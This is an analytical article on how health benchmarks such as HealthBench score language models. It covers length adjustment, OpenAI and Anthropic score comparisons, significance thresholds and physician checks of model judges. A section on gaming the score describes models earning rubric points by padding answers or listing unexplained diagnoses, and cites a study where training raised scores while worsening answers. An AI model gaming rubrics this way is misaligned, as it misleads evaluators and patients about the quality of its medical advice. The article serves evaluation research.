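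To set the rates, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings, which control how long a model's replies are. It then estimated how many points a given amount of extra text adds, assuming a straight-line relationship. Varying one model's setting is a better test than comparing a terse model with a wordy one, because two models also differ in knowledge.

The rates probably differ partly because the tests leave different amounts of room for improvement. Models already score about 95 on Consensus, so longer answers can add little to the score, but models miss most of the points on Hard. This can't be the whole explanation, because recent models score about as well on HealthBench Professional as on HealthBench, yet the Professional rate is half as large.

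GPT-6 Astra's raw score on HealthBench Professional was 68.2, and its answers averaged 3,185 characters, which is 1,185 over the reference length. The penalty is 1.47 points per 500 extra characters, or 3.48 points in this case. Subtracting it gives 64.7, which matches the published adjusted score.

The same arithmetic can reveal small reporting errors. OpenAI gives GPT-5.5's average answer length on HealthBench Professional as 3,818 characters in a table and 3,893 in the text below it, but only 3,818 fits the published scores.

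### When raw and adjusted scores disagree

Of the five models that OpenAI compared in April, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score on HealthBench, 64.2, and the lowest score after the correction for length, 50.9. Its answers averaged 4,222 characters, and the correction took off 13.3 points for that length. On raw scores alone, GPT-5.1 would have looked like a slight improvement on GPT-5.

Correcting for length can also turn a decline into a gain. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the raw HealthBench score fell from 58.4 to 55.6, while the average answer shrank from 2,313 characters to 1,764. The formula subtracts 1.9 points from the older model's score because its average answer is over 2,000 characters, and adds 1.4 to the newer model's because its average is under. The adjusted scores are 56.5 and 57.0, so a raw loss of 2.8 points becomes a gain of 0.5.

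The two models that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in August also gained from the length adjustment because their answers were shorter. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) compares them with GPT-5.5 Instant, which they replaced. The new Sol beat Instant on HealthBench by 1.2 points before the adjustment and 3.6 points after it, so two thirds of the reported gain came from shorter answers. OpenAI also says that the new Luna improved on Instant in every evaluation. That is true of the adjusted scores, but Luna's raw HealthBench score was slightly lower than Instant's (50.7 against 50.9), so all of its 1.9-point gain on that test came from the length adjustment.

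The table puts these cases beside two others from OpenAI's cards:

| Change of model | Test | Raw change | Change in average length | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | HealthBench | +1.1 | +1,318 | −6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | HealthBench | −2.8 | −549 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | HealthBench | +1.2 | −408 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | HealthBench | −0.2 | −355 | +1.9 |
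| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | HealthBench | −6.2 | −1,144 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | HealthBench Professional | +4.1 | −43 | +4.2 |

Luna's result is a real improvement in one sense, because the model earned almost the same points as GPT-5.5 Instant in 18% fewer characters. Most readers would prefer the shorter answer if nothing important was missing.

The change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret. Sol may have cut padding that happened to meet criteria, or it may have stopped telling people things they needed to know. The average score doesn't show which, but OpenAI could find out by checking which kinds of criteria Sol missed. A loss confined to completeness criteria would be less worrying than a loss on accuracy criteria.

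The gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on OpenAI's rate of 2.99 points per 500 characters on HealthBench being almost exactly right. If the true rate were 2.55, the gain would be zero. Astra's 0.6-point lead over GPT-5 would disappear at 2.71, only 9% below OpenAI's rate, so these comparisons are best read as ties.

Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional doesn't have this problem. The two models' answers differ in length by only 43 characters on average, so almost any adjustment rate gives the same result. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra on that test doesn't have it either, at 17.2 points raw and 18.5 adjusted. When both scores are available and rise by similar amounts, the length adjustment isn't producing the gain.

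### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On HealthBench Professional, the length adjustment lowers Claude Opus 5's score more than any OpenAI model's in the tables. It falls 13.6 points, from 73.4 to 59.8, compared with 8.4 points for GPT-5.1. Anthropic says it used OpenAI's published method. If it also used OpenAI's rate of 1.47 points per 500 characters, the drop implies that Opus 5's answers were 4,626 characters over the reference length (13.6 ÷ 1.47 × 500), or about 6,600 characters in all. That is around 1,100 words per reply, twice the length of Astra's.

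Anthropic describes Opus 5's raw score as the highest of any Claude model, ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 70.3. But Anthropic had already published a score of 66.0 for Mythos 5 in the June 2026 card for that model and Claude Fable 5, in a chart labelled as length-adjusted. The GPT-5.5 score in the same comparison, 51.8, is also OpenAI's adjusted figure. Opus 5 therefore leads Mythos 5 by 3.1 points on raw scores but trails it by 6.2 on adjusted scores.

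The same reversal occurs on the original HealthBench. The lengths below are estimates from the formula, rounded to the nearest hundred. For Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, the raw scores come from the July card and the adjusted scores from the June card, so small differences between runs could affect the estimates.

| Model | Professional: raw | Professional: adjusted | Implied length | HealthBench: raw | HealthBench: adjusted | Implied length |
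|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.3 | 56.9 | 3,200 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 1,900 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 70.3 | 66.0 | 3,500 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.4 | 59.8 | 6,600 | 67.1 | 57.8 | 3,600 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.2 | 62.1 | 6,100 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 3,100 |

Opus 5's raw scores were higher than those of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by 13.1 points on Professional and 8.3 on HealthBench, but its answers were roughly twice as long. After adjusting for length, the gain on Professional shrinks to 2.9 points and the gain on HealthBench becomes a loss of 1.5.

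Anthropic also changed which score it emphasised. In June, its summary table gave only adjusted scores. In July, it ranked the models by raw score in the text and gave an adjusted score there only for Opus 5. The charts show both scores, so Anthropic did not hide the adjusted results, but someone reading only the text would get the wrong impression of how Opus 5 compares with Mythos 5.

Anthropic followed the July pattern in September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported raw HealthBench Professional scores of 74.2 for Fable 5.1 and 68.9 for Fable 5. In OpenAI's rerun of the Claude models, Fable 5.1 scored 2.8 points lower than Fable 5. Refusals could account for part of that decline, but length is a better explanation. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. If its answers were about as long as Mythos 5's, the length adjustment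 would take 7.8 points more from Fable 5.1 than from Fable 5. Fable 5.1's raw lead of 5.3 points would then become a deficit of 2.5, close to the 2.8 OpenAI found.

The score of 66.0 that LLM Stats lists for Claude Fable 5 almost certainly belongs to Mythos 5. In the June card, Anthropic reported a HealthBench Professional score of exactly 66.0 for Mythos 5 and none for Fable 5. That score is already length-adjusted, so the 5.1-point gap between it and OpenAI's result for Fable 5 must have another cause, such as the judge or the safeguards.

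### Does OpenAI's rate fit other companies' models?

OpenAI estimated its rates from OpenAI models. Another developer's model might earn more or fewer points from an extra paragraph, depending on what it tends to add. If Claude lengthens its answers mostly with caveats and background that no rubric mentions, the extra length adds little to its raw score, and the formula subtracts more points than the length added.

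Mythos 5 probably does better than Opus 5 on length-adjusted scores, even if OpenAI's rate is well above the right rate for Claude. On HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 leads by 3.1 points before the adjustment, which lowers its score by 9.3 points more than Mythos 5's. The two models would therefore tie if the right rate for Claude were a third of OpenAI's. On HealthBench, they would tie at about half of OpenAI's rate. The size of Mythos 5's lead is uncertain because it depends on the rate.

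OpenAI's rerun with a different judge ranked Fable 5 first, Fable 5.1 second and Opus 5 third. This supports the order from Anthropic's adjusted scores, which is the same if Mythos 5 stands in for Fable 5. But OpenAI applied its own length adjustment in the rerun too, so the agreement doesn't show whether the adjustment rate suits Claude. Any outside group with the budget could test that directly by running Opus 5 at several verbosity settings and measuring how its score changes with answer length.

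The choice of rate also affects how the two companies compare. By their own figures, Fable 5.1 beats GPT-6 Astra by 6.0 points on raw Professional scores and loses by 2.6 on adjusted ones. Neither margin is reliable because the companies used different judges, but the length adjustment alone shifts the comparison by 8.6 points in favour of OpenAI, which designed the method. However, the method lowered the scores of every GPT-5 model in the card that introduced it, and Anthropic has adopted it even though its own scores fall as a result.

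### Straight lines, short answers and the 2,000-character mark

Scores are unlikely to rise at the same rate at every length. A rubric contains a limited number of points, so once an answer has met most of the criteria, another 500 characters can add very little to its score. Scores should therefore rise steeply at first and then flatten. If so, correcting with a single rate subtracts too much from very long answers and adds too little to short ones.

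The length penalty is least certain for the models that lose the most points to it, and Opus 5 is the model most likely to be affected. Its implied average of 6,600 characters on HealthBench Professional is well above the longest average among the OpenAI models in the tables, GPT-5.1's 4,863. OpenAI's wordiest settings may have produced longer answers than that.

The flattening should also make the rates outdated. As models improve, they leave fewer criteria for extra text to meet, so an extra 500 characters should raise the score less. OpenAI used the same four rates in September as in April, although its best raw score on HealthBench Professional had risen 11 points by then.

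The formula does not cap the bonus for short answers. A blank reply would receive a bonus of 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, not far below GPT-5.3 Instant's raw score of 17.8. In practice, a blank reply would also lose points wherever a rubric penalises an omission, and no developer would submit one. But the bonus already makes up a good part of some published scores. For example, GPT-6 Sol's adjusted score of 30.1 on Hard includes 8.0 points for brevity.

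Changing the reference length from 2,000 to 3,000 characters would raise every adjusted Professional score by 2.9 points, so the gaps between models would stay the same. The choice of reference length matters only when someone compares an adjusted score with a raw one or interprets an adjusted score on its own.

Using one rate for a whole test is a more serious weakness. A yes-or-no question and a request for a referral letter get the same penalty per character, although 3,000 characters would be far too long for the first and perhaps right for the second. HealthBench is also multilingual, and an answer in Chinese would need far fewer characters than an English one with the same content, so its adjusted score would be higher. Most of these effects cancel when two models answer the same conversations, but not if one model writes at length only when the task calls for it and the other does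 so everywhere, because the formula adjusts both equally if their average lengths match.

### Can a model still game the score?

OpenAI says its prompts don't give models the details of the length penalty, so a model can't shorten its answers during the test to suit the formula. A developer can still train for shorter answers. The average length of OpenAI models' HealthBench answers fell from 4,222 characters for GPT-5.1 to 2,313 for GPT-5.5 and about 1,760 for GPT-6 Astra. This trend is not evidence of gaming, because much of the fall came before or with the card that introduced the adjustment, and users have their own reasons to want shorter replies. But brevity now contributes to scores that OpenAI presents as health performance.

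The adjustment works well against very long answers. At the HealthBench rate, a model would lose 53 points if all its answers were as long as the 10,900-character fever reply in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The trained model's overall gain of 5.5 points would disappear if training had lengthened its answers by more than about 920 characters on average.

The formula is much less effective against short additions. On that study's rubrics, naming an extra item without analysis added 7.3 points, but the formula deducts only 0.6 points for a 100-character phrase at the HealthBench rate and 0.3 at the Professional rate. If each item added a similar number of points on those tests, a model could list many diagnoses, explain none of them, and keep nearly all the points.

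## Deciding whether a gain is larger than chance

After the length adjustment, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.2 points on HealthBench Professional. A different set of 525 conversations, or a second run on the same set, would have produced a different lead. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Readers therefore need to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

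### Conversations, answers and verdicts

The choice of conversations is one source of chance. The 525 conversations are a sample of the requests clinicians might make, and a different 525 would give each model a slightly higher or lower score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simple example. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each gives the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is still not reliably better, because a new set of 100 questions would typically change a model's score by about 5.

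The model's answers also vary. It may list the warning signs of a heart attack in one run and forget them in the next.

The judge may also mark a borderline criterion "met" on one pass and "not met" on another. These random errors have little effect on the overall score because it combines so many verdicts. If each case has ten equally weighted criteria and the judge gets one verdict in twenty wrong at random, the errors add about 7 points of noise to a case's score but only 0.3 points to the mean over 525 cases. Errors that consistently raise or consistently lower scores don't cancel out, and the formulas in this section don't account for them.

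Repeating a test reduces only some of the random variation in its score. Averaging Anthropic's five HealthBench trials leaves a fifth of the variance (the squared spread) caused by changes in the model's answers and the judge's verdicts. It doesn't reduce the variance from the choice of conversations, because all five trials use the same ones. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), changes in the model's answers cause two thirds of the variance, so four runs halve the total and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds.

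Developers can also make a model more repeatable by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. A question the model used to answer correctly 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question it answered correctly 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. In his true-or-false example, the variation between runs disappears but the variation between questions triples.

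### The standard error, with and without pairing

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one that an unlimited supply of similar conversations would give. For a mean over $n$ conversations whose case scores have a standard deviation (spread) of $s$ points,

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If conversation scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average score is 1.31 points for 525 conversations and 0.42 points for 5,000. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

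Published results support the figure of 30 points for the spread per case. Inspect Evals reports standard errors of 1.7 to 2.1 points for runs on 250 conversations from HealthBench and its two subsets. Multiplying these by the square root of 250 gives a spread of 27 to 33 points per case, with an average of about 30 for the original HealthBench. Those runs used older models and a small judge, and none covered HealthBench Professional, so 30 is still an assumption for that test.

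The difference between two models, A and B, is noisier than either score. If all one has is the two standard errors,

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

For HealthBench Professional, this gives a standard error of 1.85 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. To meet that standard, the difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 3.6 points.

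This calculation wastes information, because both models answered the same conversations. If a conversation is hard for both, the two low scores largely cancel when one subtracts them. A paired comparison takes the difference on each conversation first and then measures how much those differences vary. With $\rho$ for the correlation between the models' case scores,

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

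At a correlation of 0.6, the standard error on HealthBench Professional falls to 1.17 points, and the difference needed falls to 2.3 points. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. That implies a correlation of about 0.5 and a threshold of 2.6 points. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so this finding may not hold for benchmarks graded with rubrics.

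Pairing and averaging repeated runs work best together, since each reduces noise that the other leaves. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that an ordinary comparison needs a gap of 11 points. Either method alone lowers that to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Most system cards don't give outsiders enough data to run a paired test, which requires both models' scores on every case, or at least the correlation between those scores. Miller asks developers to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations. This takes little work because *evalci* automates it, using methods that are all decades old.

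### Testing Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol

The thresholds below assume a spread of 30 points and, for the paired column, a correlation of 0.6. For Consensus, they assume a spread of 21 points, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 100 that average 95.5.

| Test | Conversations | Gain needed, unpaired | Gain needed, paired | Astra's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 525 | 3.6 | 2.3 | +4.2 |
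| HealthBench | 5,000 | 1.2 | 0.7 | +1.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.7 | +3.5 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 3,671 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Three of the four gains pass the stricter unpaired test. The HealthBench gain barely passes, and with a spread of 33 points the threshold would rise to 1.3, equal to the gain. On HealthBench Professional, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.6 to 7.8 points unpaired and from 1.9 to 6.5 paired. Astra is probably better than Sol on this test, but its true lead could be well above or below the reported 4.2 points.

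OpenAI's September correction changed the result of the unpaired test. At launch, Astra's reported lead was 2.9 points, short of the 3.6 needed to pass. That lead would have passed a paired test if the correlation between the two models' scores was above about 0.36, but nobody outside OpenAI could have checked the correlation.

The gains on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard are not independent evidence, because the 1,000 hard conversations are part of the 5,000. Before the length adjustment, Astra gained 3.1 points on the hard conversations and 1.3 on the whole set. The other 4,000 must have gained about 0.85 points, which is right at the paired threshold for a set of that size. Most of the evidence for progress on the original test therefore comes from the hard conversations.

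The two models may still differ on Consensus even though the score is unchanged, because the interval runs from about one point worse to one point better. To conclude that nothing important changed, a developer would have to decide beforehand the largest change it would consider unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

A comparison can also miss a real gain. If Astra's true lead were 3.6 points, the difference would be statistically significant in only half of unpaired comparisons on 525 conversations. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gain would have to be about 5.2 points in an unpaired comparison or 3.3 in a paired one. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, and HealthBench Professional has about half that.

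The uncertainty may be larger than these figures imply. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Solomon Messing's finding that typical test pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, the paired threshold on HealthBench Professional would be between 3.8 and 5.7 points, and Astra's gain would be borderline. Some of the noise that such pipelines miss comes from choices such as the prompt wording and which model is the judge. Two models tested under the same set-up share those choices, so part of this noise should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

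### A science test with 115 problems

On a small test, the gap between two scores must be far larger before it can be distinguished from chance. SpatialBench, made by the company LatchBio, tests how well models analyse data that map gene activity to positions in a tissue slice. On SpatialBench Verified, a version with 115 externally validated problems, Anthropic reports 72.5% for Claude Opus 5, which it calls the top score, and 69.2% for Claude Mythos 5.

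The lead of 3.3 points is equivalent to about four problems. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the spread follows from the score itself:

$$s = 100\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers. This gives about 45 points for Opus 5 and 46 for Mythos 5, so their standard errors are 4.2 and 4.3. An unpaired difference would need to reach 11.7 points, and a paired one 7.4 at a correlation of 0.6. Detecting a gap of 3.3 points without pairing would take about 1,450 problems.

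Repeated trials would lower the threshold, but Anthropic doesn't say in its description of this test how many it ran. In the pattern that Wang fitted to other right-or-wrong tests, half of the variance comes from a model answering the same question differently on different trials. If that holds here, the threshold after five trials would still be 3.7 points, even if exactly the same problems were hard for both models. The result doesn't show which model is better at this work.

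Results on part of a small test can easily mislead. LatchBio's *New Frontier Models Are Faster, Not More Reliable, at Spatial Biology* compares successive models on the full set of 159 tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 57.65% and GPT-5.4 57.44%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 52.41% and Opus 4.6 52.83%. LatchBio called both pairs flat. But on tasks from the Xenium laboratory platform, Opus 4.7 led Opus 4.6 by 11.1 points. With five platforms and roughly 32 tasks on each, Wang's rule gives a threshold of about 17 points for single attempts. Repeated runs would lower that threshold, but an 11-point lead on the best of five platforms is weak evidence that Opus 4.7 is better at Xenium tasks in particular.

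### Many tests and the best of several settings

The 5% convention assumes one comparison. OpenAI's launch page compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 38 tests. If the models were equally good and the tests independent, about two of the differences would look significant by luck, and one of those would probably favour Astra. It is therefore risky to pick one small gain from a long list and treat it as a finding. Astra did better on all 38 tests, which luck can't explain, though OpenAI chose which tests to publish.

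A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For the four versions of HealthBench, this raises the unpaired threshold to 4.6 points on Professional, 1.5 on the original and 3.4 on Hard. Only the gain on Hard still exceeds its threshold, although all three gains do with pairing. The correction is strict here because the tests overlap, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the case scores that OpenAI hasn't published.

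HealthBench's seven themes also give several chances to find a favourable result in a single run. If nothing had changed and the themes behaved independently, at least one would show a significant difference 30% of the time. For the 482 emergency conversations, a gain must reach 3.8 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, even before any correction for looking at the other six themes.

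Several weak results can be stronger evidence together than any one of them alone. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on eight of the nine life-science results for which Anthropic gives both scores, mostly by 1 to 3 points. If each result were a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. This is better evidence than the SpatialBench result alone, but it is still not strong, because Anthropic selected the tests and some of them measure similar skills.

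Reporting the best of several settings, as OpenAI does on its launch page, creates a different bias. Suppose a model performs equally well at five effort settings, and half the variance in its case scores comes from variation in its answers and the judge's grading. On HealthBench Professional, the best of the five scores would exceed the model's true level by about 1.1 points on average. The bias mostly cancels if both models get the same number of tries, but a rival tested at only one setting would be disadvantaged.

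Anthropic avoids this in its health results by using maximum effort throughout, but not in its results on FrontierBench, a test of 74 technical tasks. There it reported 44.4% for Opus 5 at the second-highest effort setting and called this the best result. It noted that maximum effort gave 43%, a difference "within noise". Disclosing both numbers lets readers see how much the choice of setting raised the score. Developers could also choose the setting using separate questions, then report whatever score it gets on the real test.

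### What a printed interval includes

OpenAI reports no intervals for HealthBench in the GPT-6 Astra card. Anthropic's HealthBench charts for Opus 5 show 95% intervals, but Anthropic doesn't explain in the captions how it calculated them.

An interval can cover only the variation between the five trials, or it can also cover the choice of conversations. If half of the variance comes from the conversations, the first kind would extend about 0.8 points either side of a HealthBench Professional score and the second about 2.0. A reader can get some idea of which kind the chart shows by measuring its error bars. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, for intervals that cover only the variation between runs. Such intervals show only whether the same model would get a similar score on the same questions.

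Pooling repeated trials can also make the interval too narrow. Five trials on 525 conversations produce 2,625 answers, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.59 points. But the five answers to one conversation share its difficulty, so they carry less information than five answers to different conversations. *SpatialBench* (2025) avoids this problem by averaging the three runs of each task before calculating the interval.

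Questions can also come in related groups. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, tripled once he accounted for the grouping. If some physicians wrote several HealthBench Professional conversations each, those conversations may resemble one another, which would make the thresholds above too low.

The AI models in LatchBio's tests make the same mistake with biological data. One task has about 10,000 readings from eight donors, and the readings from each donor are related. In a careful analysis, about 1.2% of genes differ between the sexes. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 treated the readings as independent and reported the same wrong figure, 93.876%, in all six runs.

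A correctly calculated interval may still be mislabeled. Inspect Evals' documentation gives an example score of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.08 and calls 0.61 to 0.77 the 95% interval. That range extends only one standard error on either side of the score, so it is roughly a 68% interval. The 95% interval would be 0.53 to 0.85.

### The noise ceiling

Adding conversations to a test shrinks the standard error but doesn't correct marking errors. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, where marking errors outweigh real differences between models, and a larger test would not raise that ceiling.

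A rubric might have ten equally weighted criteria, of which seven are sound, two ask for details that only one physician would want, and one contradicts current guidance. If the judge also misses one in ten of the points that an answer earns, an excellent answer would score about 63%. A model already near that level could still raise its score by guessing what the rubric's author wanted, but patients would not benefit. Disagreement between physicians is one cause of flawed criteria, and it also limits the judge.

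Models can still score higher than Astra's raw 56.9 on HealthBench, since GPT-5.1 reached a raw score of 64.2 with long answers. But OpenAI's claim of a ceiling implies that higher scores no longer reliably indicate a better model. Astra's gain of 1.3 points can therefore be larger than chance and still be weak evidence that its advice is better. The larger gain on the hard conversations suggests that this part of the test may still distinguish better models, unless Astra has merely become better at matching the rubrics.

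Reaching HealthBench's ceiling is different from mastering a test. A perfect score on MedQA, for example, leaves no errors to find, but models near HealthBench's ceiling still miss about 40% of the points. Some of those misses may be real medical failures that the scores don't distinguish from grading errors. Replacing the benchmark makes sense in both cases, though only mastery reflects well on the model.

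The 4.5 points missing from the Consensus score of 95.5 could reflect faults in the answers or errors in marking. Physicians could settle this by reading the answers that lost points. If most of those answers turned out to be fine, the missing points would be mostly marking error.

Flat scores alone can't establish a ceiling. Inspect Evals lists a score of 48 for physicians who worked with answers from April 2025 models and 49 for the models alone, but better answers were possible, since GPT-5 later reached a raw score of 63.1. A more direct check would use what *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls positive controls, which are cases with a known difference. Physicians would deliberately improve a set of answers, and the judge would score both versions. If the score barely moved, the ceiling would be real.

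### Detectable gains and gains that matter to patients

Statistical significance depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the gain. With enough conversations, even a tenth of a point would be significant. To judge whether a gain matters, it helps to convert it back into criteria.

Inspect Evals gives a sample rubric for a woman with diabetes who is afraid of starting insulin. The positive criteria add up to 22 points, and explaining why she needs insulin is worth 5 of them, or 23% of the case score. If every rubric looked like this, Astra's gain on HealthBench Professional would mean meeting one more 5-point criterion in about every five conversations, and its gain on the original HealthBench would mean one more in every seventeen. Whether patients would notice depends on which criteria those are. Explaining something the woman's doctor has already told her would help her little,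 but leaving out a warning about low blood sugar could put her in hospital.

Clinical trials set in advance the smallest difference that would matter to patients. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives such a figure for its HealthBench results.

An important improvement can also be too small to detect in the mean score. Suppose a new model halves the share of dangerous answers from 2% to 1%, and each dangerous answer lowers the score for that conversation by 50 points. The mean score rises by half a point, which is below every threshold for HealthBench and HealthBench Professional in the table above. On the 525 conversations of HealthBench Professional, the number of dangerous answers would fall from about ten to five, a drop that chance could easily produce. The 5,000 conversations of the original HealthBench would be enough to detect the change, but only by counting dangerous answers instead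 of averaging points.

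## Testing a model judge against physicians

A count of dangerous answers is accurate only if the judge identifies them correctly, and every other score also depends on the judge's accuracy. To check a judge, researchers have physicians mark a sample of the same answers and use the physicians' labels as the reference standard.

### The procedure

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, give a protocol for testing judges on clinical tasks. They also assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers from clinicians and AI models. For a rubric benchmark such as HealthBench, a sound test goes in this order:

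1. Fix the rubrics and collect answers from several models, weak ones as well as strong ones. If every answer is good, the sample can't show whether the judge recognises a bad one. Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 answers.
2. Have at least two physicians label each criterion "met" or "not met". They should work separately and without seeing the judge's verdicts, which could sway them.
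3. Measure how far the physicians agree with each other.
4. Run the judge on the same answers, with the prompt and settings it will have in the benchmark, and compare its verdicts with the physicians' labels on the same measure.
5. Sort the disagreements by direction and by type of criterion. A judge that wrongly gives points needs a different remedy from one that wrongly withholds them.
6. Publish the judge's name and version, its prompt, and both agreement figures.

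A model judge's rate of agreement with physicians means little without the rate at which physicians agree with each other. If the judge matches a physician on 76% of criteria, that looks poor when a second physician would match on 90%, but respectable when the second physician would also match on 76%.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) followed most of these steps for a Japanese adaptation of 79 HealthBench conversations. The team budgeted 15 minutes per case for each physician to check the rubric and mark an answer. At that rate, two physicians could check 50 cases in about 25 hours of combined work, which is little time for a company that publishes health scores with every release. The team also wrote down its rule for choosing a judge before comparing any candidates. Among other conditions, a judge's verdicts had to agree on at least 90% of criteria across three runs.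 Setting the rule in advance stops a developer from trying several judges and measures and then reporting the most flattering combination.

### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of criteria on which two raters give the same label. It can be high even when the judge ignores the answer it is grading. If physicians find 90% of criteria met, a judge that always returns "met" will agree with them 90% of the time.

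Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = m_1 m_2 + (1 - m_1)(1 - m_2)$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the shares of criteria that each rater marks "met". $p_e$ is the share of criteria the raters would agree on if they assigned labels at random at those rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

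Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. With $\pi$ for the average of $m_1$ and $m_2$, it uses

$$p_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$$

Macro F1 scores each label separately. For one label,

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $b$ is the number of criteria to which both raters give that label, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers to which each rater gives it. Macro F1 is the average of the result for "met" and the result for "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one.

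Suppose physicians mark 90 of 100 criteria as "met" and 10 as "not met", while the judge marks all 100 as "met". Raw agreement is 90%. Chance agreement for kappa is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. F1 is 2 × 90 / (90 + 100) = 0.95 for the "met" label and 0 for the "not met" label, so macro F1, their average, is 0.47.

A second judge does some real work. It finds five of the ten unmet criteria but wrongly fails five of the 90 met ones, so its raw agreement is also 90%. The four measures rate the two judges as follows:

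| Measure | Always returns "met" | Finds half of the unmet criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The judge that reads the answer scores clearly higher on kappa and macro F1 than the one that never reads it, but slightly lower on AC1. A high AC1 on lopsided labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge works.

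Kappa can also be low even when raters almost always agree. When the physicians in the Japanese study reviewed the wording of the criteria, they agreed on 93.7% of them, nearly always that nothing needed fixing, yet kappa was close to zero. With so few objections, kappa depended on a handful of disagreements. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MedRealMM*, preferred AC1 for this reason. The simplest solution is to publish the four counts behind the measures (both "met", both "not met", and the two kinds of disagreement), so that readers can calculate whichever measure they trust.

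If the labels are evenly split, a judge that flips a coin gets a macro F1 of about 0.5, so a score of 0.67 is only about a third of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

### Do judges match physicians?

When OpenAI released HealthBench, it claimed that its judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. In studies of other medical tests, some judges have met this standard and others have fallen far short.

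*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4.1 as the judge. It takes real cases from online medical communities, and a small language model turns verified physicians' replies into criteria. Two physicians marked answers to 50 cases, with 292 criteria in all. They agreed with each other at a macro F1 of 0.89, while the judge reached only 0.76. The judge's score has a sampling error of about 0.05 either way, or somewhat more because criteria for the same answer are related, so chance probably doesn't explain the 0.13 gap. *LiveMedBench* concludes that the judge is an effective stand-in for physicians, but it fell short of the standard set by OpenAI's claim.

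GRAND-ROUNDS shows how much a judge's reliability depends on the task. Buckley and colleagues tested eight models as judges, without any special training, on five tasks that physicians had already scored for published studies. Here agreement doesn't refer to single criteria. It means a score within one point of the physicians' on a five-point scale, or within 10% of the maximum on the other scales. The table gives the results for the three proprietary models:

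| Task | Physicians with each other | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% |
| Quality of consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% |
| Emergency department diagnosis | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% |

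None of the eight models matched physicians on all five tasks. The best model for each task did at least as well as physicians on three of the five, but this overstates how reliable the models are, because someone choosing a judge for a new task doesn't yet know which will be best. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of three models on consultation notes and the worst on diagnostic reasoning. When agreement was measured with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, models did better than physicians only on the emergency cases.

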